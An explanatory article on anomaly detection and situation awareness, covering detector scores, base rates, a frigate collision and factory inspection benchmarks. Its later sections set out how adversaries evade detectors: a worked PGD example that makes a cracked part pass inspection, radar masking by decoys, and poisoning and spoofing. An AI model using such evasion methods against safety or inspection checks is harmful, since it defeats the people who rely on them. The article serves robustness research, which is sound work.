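# Anomaly detection and situation awareness in AI systems under deliberate deception

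## What are anomaly detection and situation awareness, and what does an adversary change?

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with finding inputs that do not fit the usual pattern, such as a card payment from the wrong continent, a cut in a length of carpet or a login at four in the morning. Situation awareness, a term from the study of pilots, ship's officers and other people who operate systems in real time, means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A camera on a production line needs little beyond anomaly detection. An uncrewed ship needs both, because after detecting an odd light on the water, its software must also work out what the light belongs to and where it is heading. Both tasks are hard even when problems come from worn bearings, fog or tired crews, and deliberate deception makes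 them harder in ways that ordinary testing does not reveal.

### What a detector computes

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, if p(x) is the probability density of normal data at an input x, the anomalies are the inputs for which p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a cut-off low enough that normal data rarely fall below it. In practice, p is almost always unknown. Examples of anomalies are scarce, and too varied for a few to represent the rest, so detectors usually learn an approximation of p from data that are mostly normal and mostly unlabelled. For such a detector, an anomaly is an input that departs from its learned approximation of normal data, which may be wrong.

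Whether something is an anomaly can depend on its context. A price of one dollar for an Apple share was ordinary before 1997 but would be an anomaly now, and frost is normal in Antarctica but very odd in the Amazon. In a group anomaly, each item looks normal on its own but the set is unusual, as can happen with a series of related network attacks. Ruff and colleagues also distinguish low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet, from semantic ones, such as a dog in a collection of cat photographs. In their example, a white cat's pixels are closer to the dog's than to the other cats', so comparing pixels will not find the dog.

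A detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher for less normal inputs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a camera inspects seven machine parts. Five are sound and score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Two are cracked and score 5 and 9. No threshold classifies all seven correctly, because one sound part scored higher than one of the cracked parts. With the threshold at 4.5, the system raises an alarm for both cracked parts and for one of the five sound parts. Its detection rate is 100%, and its false-positive rate, the share of normal inputs that wrongly raise an alarm, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 7 removes the false alarm, but the system then misses the cracked part that scored 5.

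Researchers mostly compare detectors using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold first. The curve plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. In the example, there are ten ways to pair a cracked part with a sound one. The cracked part scores higher in nine of them (the exception is 5 against 6), so the AUROC is 90%.

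AUROC ignores the threshold, but anyone who installs a detector has to choose one. Suppose the lower-scoring of the two cracked parts had scored 6.1 instead of 5. The AUROC would be 100%, but only a threshold between 6 and 6.1 would separate the cracked parts from the sound ones, and an engineer with no cracked parts to test on could find it only by luck. Zhang and Du (2026) make this complaint about industrial inspection in *Bounded AUKS*. They list five recent detectors with AUROCs between 98.6% and 99.3% at marking the faulty pixels in MVTec AD, a standard set of factory images, and argue that such figures make the problem look solved when it is not.

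### Why most alarms can be false

Whether a false-positive rate is low enough depends on how rare the anomalies are. If 100 of 1,000,000 events are hostile, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, producing 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,098 alarms, only 99, or about 1%, are real.

People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the point to computer security, starting from a medical test with the same numbers: if the test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, somebody who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If h is the share of events that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

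share of alarms that are real = h·d / (h·d + (1 − h)·f).

When h is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless f is tiny too. Raising the detection rate in the example from 99% to 100% would add a single true alarm. Lowering the false-positive rate does far more:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
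| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 99 | 91% |

Axelsson's example was a small computer network that produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 was needed for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% were real. Axelsson acknowledges that these inputs were guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. On this view, a security officer who keeps getting false alarms will soon ignore all alarms.

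AUROC does not reflect any of this, because it does not depend on the base rate. The detector in the first row of the table catches at least 99% of hostile events at every false-positive rate from 1% upwards. Its AUROC is therefore at least 98%, which is excellent by the usual standard, even though 99 of every 100 alarms it raises are false.

### Three levels of awareness on a ship's bridge

From an alarm alone an operator learns that something is unusual, and very little about what it is. The standard account of the rest comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, who in 1995 divided situation awareness into three levels. Level one is perception of the relevant things in the surroundings. At level two, comprehension, the person puts them together and grasps what they mean for the task in hand. Level three is projection, an estimate of what those things will do in the near future.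 (AI researchers also use the phrase for a language model's knowledge of itself, for instance that it is a model undergoing a test, which is a separate subject.)

Situation awareness failed at all three levels before a collision off Norway. In the early hours of 8 November 2018, the frigate *Helge Ingstad* was sailing south through the Hjeltefjord at 17 to 18 knots while the loaded oil tanker *Sola TS* set out northward from a terminal on the same fjord. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part one report on the collision on 8 November 2018* (2019), the frigate's bridge team saw strong lights ahead but failed to pick out the tanker's navigation lights and the flashes of its signalling lamp, because the tanker's forward deck lights obscured them. Radar and AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their identity and position, would have helped prevent this failure of perception,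 but the team made little use of either.

The failure of comprehension was to take the lights for a stationary object, and it made the first failure worse. The investigators found that the team had little reason to check the radar because it was sure that the object was fixed and the passage under control. A radio call from the tanker's bridge should have corrected the mistake, but the frigate's crew interpreted it to fit what they already believed. They thought they were talking to one of three northbound ships they were already tracking, according to the preliminary findings quoted in Offshore Energy's *Helge Ingstad’s Crew Members Were Unaware Sola TS Was a Moving Object*.

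Projection then followed logically. *Sola TS* asked the frigate to turn to starboard. If the lights belonged to something fixed, turning to starboard would send the frigate straight into it, and the officer of the watch thought a slight correction to port would widen the gap, according to Defense News' *Safety report slams the Norwegian Navy for training safety shortfalls* (2019). The ships collided at 04:01:15. The board's list of causes extends well beyond the bridge, to the navy's training, a vessel traffic service that had not followed the frigate, and the decision to have the frigate receive AIS signals without sending any. Endsley's levels help sort the errors but do not explain why people made them.

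Other collisions suggest that situation awareness most often fails at the first level, perception. Sandhåland, Oltedal and Eid (2015), in *Situation awareness in bridge operations*, reviewed reports on 23 collisions between service vessels and offshore installations in Norwegian waters. They found errors of situation awareness in 18, and classed 13 as perception, four as comprehension and one as projection. In one typical pattern, the crew believed they were steering by hand while the autopilot was still on. These counts need careful interpretation, because the researchers coded only the last error before impact when a crew had made several, and because an oil platform has no intentions to anticipate. The balance may shift when the other party does have intentions. *Situation Awareness and the Decision-Making Process in a Dynamic Situation* describes trainee officers on a simulated bridge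 who faced an ambiguous encounter with another ship. Their decisions depended mainly on how they read the rules and what they guessed the other vessel meant to do, with basic perception secondary.

The levels carry over to machines without much strain. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) places level one in a self-driving car's perception software and level three well inside its planning software, with comprehension as the link between the two. At sea, *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) takes up hazard detection for autonomous vessels by vision-language models, which process images and text together. Its debriefing questions for the humans who may have to take over cover whether they understood what the anomaly was, what the vessel did about it and what they themselves should do next. A bare anomaly score would leave all of that open. (Researchers can test a person's awareness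 more directly, by freezing a task, blanking the display and asking about each level in turn, a method that *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) describes.)

### From clutter to an adversary

The tanker's deck lights were clutter, meaning irrelevant signals or objects that hide or resemble what matters without anyone intending them to. The crew had them on to see what they were doing. Clutter can sink a ship, but it does not change in response to the detector. If the frigate's watch had been better at spotting navigation lights behind glare, tankers would not have rearranged their lamps to avoid being seen. Because clutter does not adapt, error rates measured on last year's clutter are a fair guide to this year's, as long as conditions stay similar.

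An adversary responds to the detector. The detector that catches 99% of hostile events does so on average over the events in some test, and an attacker who finds out what the missed 1% have in common can send only events of that kind. The detection rate then collapses, even though the detector hasn't changed. False alarms also help attackers. Axelsson mentions an old piece of security lore that the best time to beat an ordinary alarm system is during the working day, when the staff are used to false alarms.

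*Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values* (2018) assumes that anomalies come from a different process than normal data, and observes that virtually all unsupervised methods look for outliers and assume those are the anomalies. An intruder's activity also comes from a different process, but unlike a cracked bearing, an intruder can study what typical activity looks like and imitate it. Because these detectors measure only how unusual activity is, they can miss hostile activity that looks typical.

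*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks partly by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker alters an input while the system is in use so that the system misreads it, for example by putting black and white stickers on a road sign. Contamination happens earlier, when bad examples get into the data from which a detector learns what is normal. It can be accidental, but Vassilev and colleagues call it poisoning when an attacker does it on purpose. They trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

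Systems that watch the physical world face two further tricks. Spoofing means sending a sensor a counterfeit signal that it accepts as real, such as the false satellite-navigation signals that have given ships near the Strait of Hormuz wrong positions. A decoy is a real object made to pass for something else, such as an inflatable tank. A camera that photographs one correctly records a tank-shaped object, so the error arises only at Endsley's second level. Spoofing makes the picture false from the first level up, so sound reasoning from it will go wrong as it did on the frigate.

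How much damage these attacks can do depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Other attacks fall between the two, with partial knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as worth studying because they show how a system performs in the worst case. Keeping a model secret gives only limited protection. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, develop an attack on it and then use that attack on the real target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows what defence is in place and designs the attack to beat it.

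Researchers also have to limit how much an attacker may change an input, since anyone who can replace a whole image can produce any output. They usually set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed. For images, the common rule is that no pixel may change by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, each pixel may change by at most 8 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, which a person would hardly notice. Other rules limit the total change over all pixels instead. Some kinds of data have further limits, such as the requirement that disguised malware still run.

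The budget is a convention that makes experiments comparable, but real attackers are not bound by it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had doctored to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation to find the smallest effective change. A blur can shift many pixels by far more than 8 levels and still leave a logo that a hurried customer will recognise, so a detector that resists attacks within ε = 8/255 may not resist a blur.

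## How does a detector learn what is normal and ignore clutter?

A few hundred photographs of sound factory parts are far too few to estimate the density p(x) of normal images directly, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Practical detectors that learn from normal images alone instead compute an easier quantity that should be large wherever p(x) is small: the error in reconstructing the image, the distance to the nearest normal example, or an existing classifier's uncertainty. Each substitute depends on an assumption about how anomalies differ from normal inputs, and the detector misses anomalies that violate it.

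### Redrawing the input

An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The first half compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds an image x̂ from that list. Engineers train it on normal images only, adjusting the network until x̂ is as close to x as they can get it. The anomaly score is the error that remains,

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. The differences also form a map of where the defect lies.

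Suppose a network trained to rebuild sound carpet receives a carpet with a cut in it. Cuts never occurred in training, so the short list has no good way to encode one. The second half of the network fills in ordinary weave, and the cut stands out in the difference. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying assumption that a model trained only on normal samples will rebuild normal images well and abnormal regions badly. Training rewards good copies of normal images but never penalises a good copy of a defect, so a network with spare capacity may learn to copy almost anything, including cuts. But if the list is too short, the network also loses fine normal texture, and sound carpet gets a high score.

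Older autoencoders did poorly on factory images. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) compares methods on MVTec AD, the standard dataset. At marking faulty pixels, it lists an AUROC of 87% for one autoencoder and 98.1% for its own method, which does not reconstruct images. Reconstruction methods have since become somewhat more competitive. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design called INP-Former, which extracts a few prototypes of normal content from the input image and rebuilds the image from those alone, so it has nothing from which to rebuild a defect. The strongest entries in a 2025 industrial inspection contest were largely based on INP-Former.

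### Comparing with a memory bank

A nearest-neighbour detector stores examples of normal images and measures how far a new image is from the closest one. It compares the images by their features, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each image and that change little under small shifts. Comparing raw pixels would work poorly because moving a screw by three pixels changes the pixel values along its edges.

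The standard design is PatchCore, which Roth and colleagues introduced. It borrows a network that has already learned to classify everyday photographs and leaves its weights alone. Each normal image passes through the network, and PatchCore reads off the middle layers, because the last layers have lost fine detail and are specialised for telling apart the categories of everyday photographs. Every position in those layers yields a vector that describes one small patch of the image. PatchCore averages it with the vectors around it, in a three-by-three block, to tolerate small displacements. The vectors from all the normal images together form the memory bank M. A new image with patch vectors p₁, …, pₙ then gets

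d(pⱼ) = the smallest distance from pⱼ to any vector in M,

s(x) = the largest of d(p₁), …, d(pₙ).

The score is a maximum because one bad patch is enough to make a part defective. PatchCore also raises the score somewhat when the closest vector in the bank is isolated, since resembling a rare normal patch is weaker evidence of being normal. The method relies on every anomaly containing at least one patch unlike any in the bank.

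For example, a bank might hold two vectors, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). We define the distance between two vectors as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so vectors pointing the same way are at distance 0 and vectors at right angles are at distance 1. Every vector here has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries.

| Query | Distance to (1, 0) | Distance to (0.8, 0.6) | Score |
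|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the detector passes the first query and raises an alarm for the second. Without (0.8, 0.6) in the bank, the first query would also score 0.4, because the detector would have no example of that patch, even though the patch would still be normal.

This happens in practice when the bank is small. *AnomalyDINO* (Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that can work from a single reference photograph. It uses cosine distance between features from DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabeled images. One product in the paper is a capsule with text printed on it. If the capsule in the reference photograph has its text facing away, the detector marks the text on other good capsules as a defect.

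Large banks are slow to search. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), PatchCore extracts 784 patches per image, or about 200,000 vectors for a typical product with 200 to 300 training images. PatchCore reduces the bank to a subset, which it builds by repeatedly adding the vector farthest from all those already kept. This preserves rare normal appearances, whereas a random sample would consist mostly of near-copies of the most common ones. When Roth and colleagues discarded 99% of the bank, AUROC on MVTec AD fell only from 99.1% to 99.0%, and the time per image fell from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds.

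### Why AnomalyDINO averages the top 1%

Unlike PatchCore, AnomalyDINO scores the whole image by taking the mean of the largest 1% of patch distances. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches and an ordinary patch lies at distance 0.04 from the bank. One part has a scratch covering ten patches, each at distance 0.4. Another part is sound, but a speck of dust puts one of its patches at 0.4.

| Way of combining the distances | Scratched part | Sound part with a speck |
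|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean of all 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Mean of the top 1% (ten patches) | 0.4 | 0.076 |

The maximum does not distinguish the two parts, and the mean over the whole image almost hides the scratch. Averaging the ten highest distances keeps the scratch's score high and lowers the speck's. Stray high distances are especially common when the bank comes from one or two photographs, because many normal patches have no close match in it. In tests with a single reference image, Damm and colleagues found that the top-1% mean gave an AUROC of 96.5% on MVTec AD and 85.6% on VisA, a second set of product photographs, compared with 95.0% and 82.4% for the maximum. With 16 reference images, the advantage on MVTec AD shrank to 0.7 points. They chose 1% in advance and did not tune it. It would be a poor choice for a product whose defects fill only one patch, since the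 average would also include nine ordinary patches and dilute the defect's score.

If every patch looks normal, no way of combining patch distances will reveal the defect. One defect in MVTec AD is a cable with two blue wires, where a normal cable has three different kinds of wire. Each blue patch closely matches one in the memory bank, and only the combination is wrong. AnomalyDINO's AUROC on these cables was 50.2%, about chance. Similarly, Roming and colleagues report that their detector, which also uses a memory bank, often misses absent parts, such as broken-off pieces and the contents of empty vials.

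### Scores taken from a classifier

Many systems already contain a classifier, such as one that sorts ships into tankers, ferries and trawlers. If it is shown a whale, it still assigns the whale to one of those classes. The whale is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input the model was not trained on. Several scores are meant to flag such inputs using numbers the classifier already computes.

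For each class k the classifier outputs a number zₖ, called a logit, which is higher the better the input fits the class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The oldest of these scores uses the maximum softmax probability, s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ. It assumes that an unfamiliar input spreads the probability over several classes. The energy score, which Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, describe as stronger in many large-scale settings, is

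E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T),

where T is a constant, often set to 1. It assumes that an unfamiliar input produces low logits across the board, which makes E higher.

The softmax and energy scores can disagree. For example, with three classes, an input with logits (12, 10, 10) and another with logits (2, 0, 0) get the same top probability, 0.79, and the same softmax score, 0.21, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Their energies at T = 1 are −12.24 and −2.24. If familiar inputs usually have energies near −12, the second input is suspicious, but the softmax score can't distinguish it from the first. Energy can also mislead. Gursoy and Mansard point out that a trained classifier may give some classes higher logits whatever the input, so part of the energy reflects which classes those are. To correct for this, they subtract the average logits over normal data before computing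 the energy.

The Mahalanobis distance works one step earlier, on the feature vector φ(x) from which the classifier computes its logits. Engineers calculate the mean feature vector μ꜀ for each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how features vary together within classes. The score is

s(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ꜀).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. If one feature normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 and another, independent of it, with a standard deviation of 1, then a deviation of 5 units adds 0.25 to the score in the first and 25 in the second. The assumption is that each class forms a single cloud around its mean and that all the clouds have the same shape. If the trawlers in the training data fall into two separate groups, their mean lies in the empty space between them, and a strange object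 close to that mean gets a score near zero. A memory bank avoids this mistake because it stores the examples themselves. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) combines the two ideas by rescaling patch features by their covariance before storing them in a bank.

All three scores miss whatever the classifier ignores. A network can learn to separate tankers from ferries by the shape of the superstructure, without encoding what is on deck. A tanker with a missile launcher on deck may then produce the same logits and features as any other tanker.

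### Keeping irrelevant variation out of the score

Product photographs contain clutter too, such as dust, shadows and marks on the surface beneath the part. Damm and colleagues show a picture of defective capsules that their detector flagged for the wrong reason, because the highest patch distances came from the background. They then masked the background, using the direction in which DINOv2's features vary most to separate it from the object. In close-up pictures, such as those of cables and transistors, the mask sometimes removed parts of the object. The method therefore checks the mask on the first reference image and turns masking off for products whose mask fails the check.

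Another remedy is to add more kinds of harmless variation to the bank. Screws lie at all angles on an inspection table, and when Damm and colleagues stored rotated copies of a single reference screw, AUROC on screws rose from 65.6% to 89.2%. But one defect in the set is a transistor mounted at the wrong angle, and with rotated copies in the bank, that transistor matched perfectly and was missed. A detector can miss real anomalies in any kind of variation it learns to ignore, so only someone who knows the product can decide whether rotation is clutter or a fault.

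The threshold has to allow for clutter as well. Roming and colleagues set theirs without any defective examples. They hold back one-eighth of the normal training images, score them, find the value that 95% of the scores fall below, and multiply it by between 1.3 and 1.5. If clutter on the production line becomes stronger than in the held-back images, more normal images will score above the threshold and trigger false alarms.

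### The radar rule for a constant false-alarm rate

Radar engineers met this problem long before anyone trained a neural network to inspect capsules. A radar sorts its echoes by distance into cells and measures the power in each. Waves and rain send back echoes of their own, and these may be many times stronger in one stretch of sea than in the next, so a single fixed threshold would fill the screen with false alarms wherever a squall passes. The constant-false-alarm-rate rule, CFAR for short, gives every cell its own threshold, based on the N cells around it:

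threshold = a × the mean power of the N neighbouring cells.

The multiplier a follows from the false-alarm probability P that the operator will accept. A common model treats clutter power as exponentially distributed, which means that a cell with average clutter μ exceeds a level t with probability exp(−t/μ). If μ were known, the threshold would be μ × ln(1/P), or 9.21μ for P = 0.0001. The radar has only an estimate of μ from N neighbours. Averaging exp(−t/μ) over all the values that the estimate might take, with independent cells, gives

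P = (1 + a/N)^(−N), and therefore a = N(P^(−1/N) − 1).

The clutter level μ has cancelled out, so the false-alarm rate is the same in a flat calm and in a squall. For N = 16 and P = 0.0001, a is about 12.45. This is higher than 9.21 because the detector estimates the mean from 16 cells, which may all be weak by chance. A radar with 100,000 cells per sweep would still produce about ten false alarms each sweep.

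Suppose the clutter has a mean power of 1 and a target returns a power of 30. The threshold is about 12.45, so the radar detects the target. If a second object with a return of 50 enters one of the 16 neighbouring cells, the mean of the neighbours becomes (15 × 1 + 50)/16 = 4.06. The threshold rises to about 50.6, and the radar no longer detects the target. Engineers call this masking, which is unrelated to the masking of backgrounds in photographs. The radar still detects the larger object, because the smaller one raises the threshold for that cell only to about 35. A large ship can hide a small boat beside it by accident, and an adversary can create the same effect deliberately with a decoy.

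The rule also assumes that the neighbours share the clutter of the cell under test, which fails at the edge of a rainstorm. Suppose a cell lies just inside rain with mean power 10, and eight of its neighbours are also in the rain while the other eight lie outside it at mean power 1. The eight outside lower the threshold, which raises the false-alarm probability to about 0.0055, 55 times the intended rate. Just outside the rain, the threshold is too high and weak targets go undetected. A common fix for masking is to replace the mean with a ranked value such as the median, which one strong return barely changes, and to use a new multiplier. The median is a less precise estimate than the mean when the clutter is uniform, so the radar loses a little sensitivity in ordinary conditions in exchange for less masking in crowded ones.

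### Results on factory images

Detectors now get almost perfect scores on the older image sets. One of these, MVTec AD, covers 15 products and textures and has 1,725 test images. In 2021, PatchCore misclassified 42 of those images, using the threshold that worked best on them, and AnomalyDINO later reached an AUROC of 99.5%. Recent work has focused on using fewer normal examples. With one normal photograph per product, PatchCore scores 83.4% and AnomalyDINO 96.6%. *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* (2026) reports 96.4% with one photograph and 98.9% with sixteen.

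Results on some products and datasets fall well below these averages. On one of VisA's two macaroni products, AnomalyDINO scored 62.2% from one photograph and 77.6% from sixteen. PatchCore, which scored 99.1% on MVTec AD, scored 65.8% on DTD-Synthetic, a set of textures, in the comparison by Nafez and colleagues.

Results on newer images are much less encouraging. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck et al., 2025) presents more than 8,000 pictures of eight harder subjects, including transparent vials, overlapping parts and extremely small defects, some of them photographed under lighting that does not occur in the training data. Researchers often grade detectors on this set by pixel F1, which combines the share of flagged pixels that are faulty with the share of faulty pixels that the detector flags. Pixel F1 is a stricter test than pixel AUROC because it requires a threshold and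 reflects how rare faulty pixels are (about 3% of pixels in MVTec AD and under 1% in VisA).

SuperADD, the detector that Roming and colleagues entered in a 2026 contest, had the best average of the methods they compared. The table shows pixel F1 for SuperADD and PatchCore on some of the objects.

| Object | PatchCore, familiar lighting | SuperADD, familiar lighting | SuperADD, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
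| Fabric | 11.5% | 88.5% | 86.1% |
| Rice | 3.8% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Vials | 2.3% | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Wall plugs | 0.0% | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| Cans | 0.3% | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Mean of all eight | 3.7% | 57.4% | 54.4% |

SuperADD is a memory-bank detector like PatchCore, so the basic method can still be improved. It extracts features with a much newer network and randomly brightens or darkens the training images by up to 20% before storing them, which may partly explain why its score drops by only three points on average under mixed lighting. It still does very poorly on the cans, some of whose defects are barely visible to the human eye.

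Low pixel scores exaggerate the problem for a factory that only needs to know which parts to reject. *RoBiS* (2025), an entry in the previous year's contest, had a pixel F1 of 1.9% on cans but an F1 of 60.9% for detecting whether a can had any defect. That is still weak, because a machine that rejected every can would score 67% if half of them were defective.

Clutter that looks like damage is even harder to ignore. *Kaputt* (2025), a large collection of photographs of damaged and undamaged goods, includes items with a hole printed on them as decoration and soft goods that crease naturally. Models trained on many labelled defects reached an AUROC of up to 94.27% but had trouble with such items, and they did worse when only a few defective examples were available. A bank of normal images does not obviously solve this problem, because a printed hole on a new design, like real damage, has no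 match in the bank.

It is doubtful that these figures fully carry over to a working production line. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), who work at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel, object in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* that the popular image sets come from controlled laboratories and show defects made on purpose. They report that new methods often do markedly worse in production, even when nobody is trying to fool them. When Nafez and colleagues did try to fool seven standard detectors that had scored 98% or more on MVTec AD, all seven fell below 14%.

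## How can an attacker make an anomaly look normal?

Nafez and colleagues pushed the performance of seven factory detectors below 14% without changing any pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They found the changes with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in this field. PGD is a white-box attack because the attacker must calculate how the anomaly score responds to every pixel.

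### Following the gradient

The gradient of a score s at an image x, written ∇s(x), is a list with one entry for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the score rises as that value increases. The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients of this kind, so anyone who holds a copy of the model can get them cheaply. Starting from the original image x₀ = x, the attacker repeats the step

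xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + y · α · sign(∇s(xₜ))).

The attack lowers the score of an anomaly (y = −1) and raises the score of a normal input (y = +1). The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero entry moves by the same step size α. If a value has moved more than ε from where it started, the projection Π then brings it back to exactly ε away. Π also keeps every value between black and white.

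Suppose an image has three pixels and a detector raises an alarm when the score s(x) = 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ exceeds 23.5. The attacker has a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 5. The gradient is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) everywhere, so its signs are (+, −, +).

| | Cracked part | Score | Sound part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (100, 60, 80) | 26 | (90, 65, 70) | 21 |
| After step 1 | (95, 65, 75) | 23 | (95, 60, 75) | 24 |
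| After step 2 | (92, 68, 72) | 21.2 | (98, 57, 78) | 25.8 |

The second step would put each pixel of the cracked part 10 levels from its original value, at (90, 70, 70), so the projection pulls each one back to 8 levels. The detector now passes the cracked part and rejects the sound one. A third step would change nothing, because every pixel is at its limit and the gradient never changes. In a real detector the gradient differs from one image to the next, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

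For a linear score, the largest possible change is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 8 × 0.6 = 4.8. That sum grows with the number of pixels. If each of the roughly 150,000 values in a small colour photograph had a weight of only 0.001 or −0.001, an attacker with the same ε could move the score by 1,200. Random noise that shifts each value by 8 levels up or down would typically move it by about 3, since most of the effects cancel. A detector can therefore cope well with a noisy camera and still fail against an attack that changes each value no more than the noise does. Neural networks aren't linear, but a long-standing explanation of their weakness is that they behave almost linearly over changes this small.

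### Seven detectors after 1,000 steps

Nafez and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps with ε = 8/255 on the MVTec AD factory images. The table gives AUROC for detecting defective images.

| Detector | Basis of the score | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Distance to a memory bank | 99.1% | 3.9% |
| ReContrast | Error in reconstructing features | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| GLAD | Error in reconstructing the image | 99.3% | 11.8% |
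| SimpleNet | Training on artificially disturbed features | 99.6% | 2.3% |
| GeneralAD | Training on artificially disturbed features | 99.2% | 13.7% |
| DRAEM | Training on synthetic defects | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| GLASS | Training on synthetic defects | 99.9% | 6.7% |

No way of computing the anomaly score gave much protection, and neither did good performance on unaltered images. Results were similar on other data, including head and brain scans. The best of the seven methods averaged 12.6% under attack across eight datasets.

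These values are far worse than the 50% that guessing would give. PatchCore's 3.9% means that in about 96 of 100 pairs, the altered image of a defect-free part gets a higher anomaly score than the altered image of a defective one, so the attacker has almost completely inverted the ranking. Reversing the detector's output would not help, because it would give 96.1% on these altered images but 0.9% on ordinary ones, and an attacker who learned of the reversal would only have to flip the sign of y.

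The attack may not be the most damaging one for detection. Nafez and colleagues aimed it at both the defect map and the image's overall score, so they also tried to make the defect-free areas of a defective image look faulty. An attacker who only wanted the part to pass inspection would leave those areas alone.

### Attacking only the anomalies

A supplier trying to get cracked parts past a camera usually has no control over the pictures of sound parts. In the three-pixel example, the supplier could lower the cracked part's score to 21.2 while the sound part's score stayed at 21. The cracked part would still rank higher, so AUROC for the pair would remain 100%. But its score would be below the alarm threshold of 23.5, so the factory would ship it.

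*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) measured the two halves of the attack separately. The normal inputs came from CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs, and the anomalies came from eight other image sets. The table shows AUROC for two scores computed from one classifier, again with ε = 8/255.

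| Score | No attack | Normal inputs altered | Anomalies altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that altering both normal and anomalous inputs effectively doubles the attacker's budget. Figures close to zero therefore apply to an attacker who controls everything the camera sees. When the detector used the Mahalanobis distance, hiding the anomalies alone reduced it to chance, and causing false alarms was easier.

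A detector that uses the softmax score can do worse than chance even when the attacker alters only the anomalies, because PGD can make a classifier more confident about an altered anomaly than about most normal images. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), a 40-step attack on the anomalies cut the softmax score's AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 57.8% at ε = 2/255, 25.1% at 4/255 and 3.8% at 8/255. Even the smallest of these changes, two brightness levels, removed most of the detector's value. The energy score's AUROC fell to 3.2% at 8/255. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) had already reported that small changes to either normal or anomalous inputs easily fooled the leading detectors of the time.

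Some defences looked stronger than they were because researchers tested them by attacking the classifier's label instead of the detector's anomaly score. PGD can follow the gradient of either output. OSAD's designers had attacked the label. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.3% for OSAD's detector under that kind of attack, but only 54.4% when they attacked the anomaly score directly. Under the direct attack, the classifier still labelled 77.7% of images correctly.

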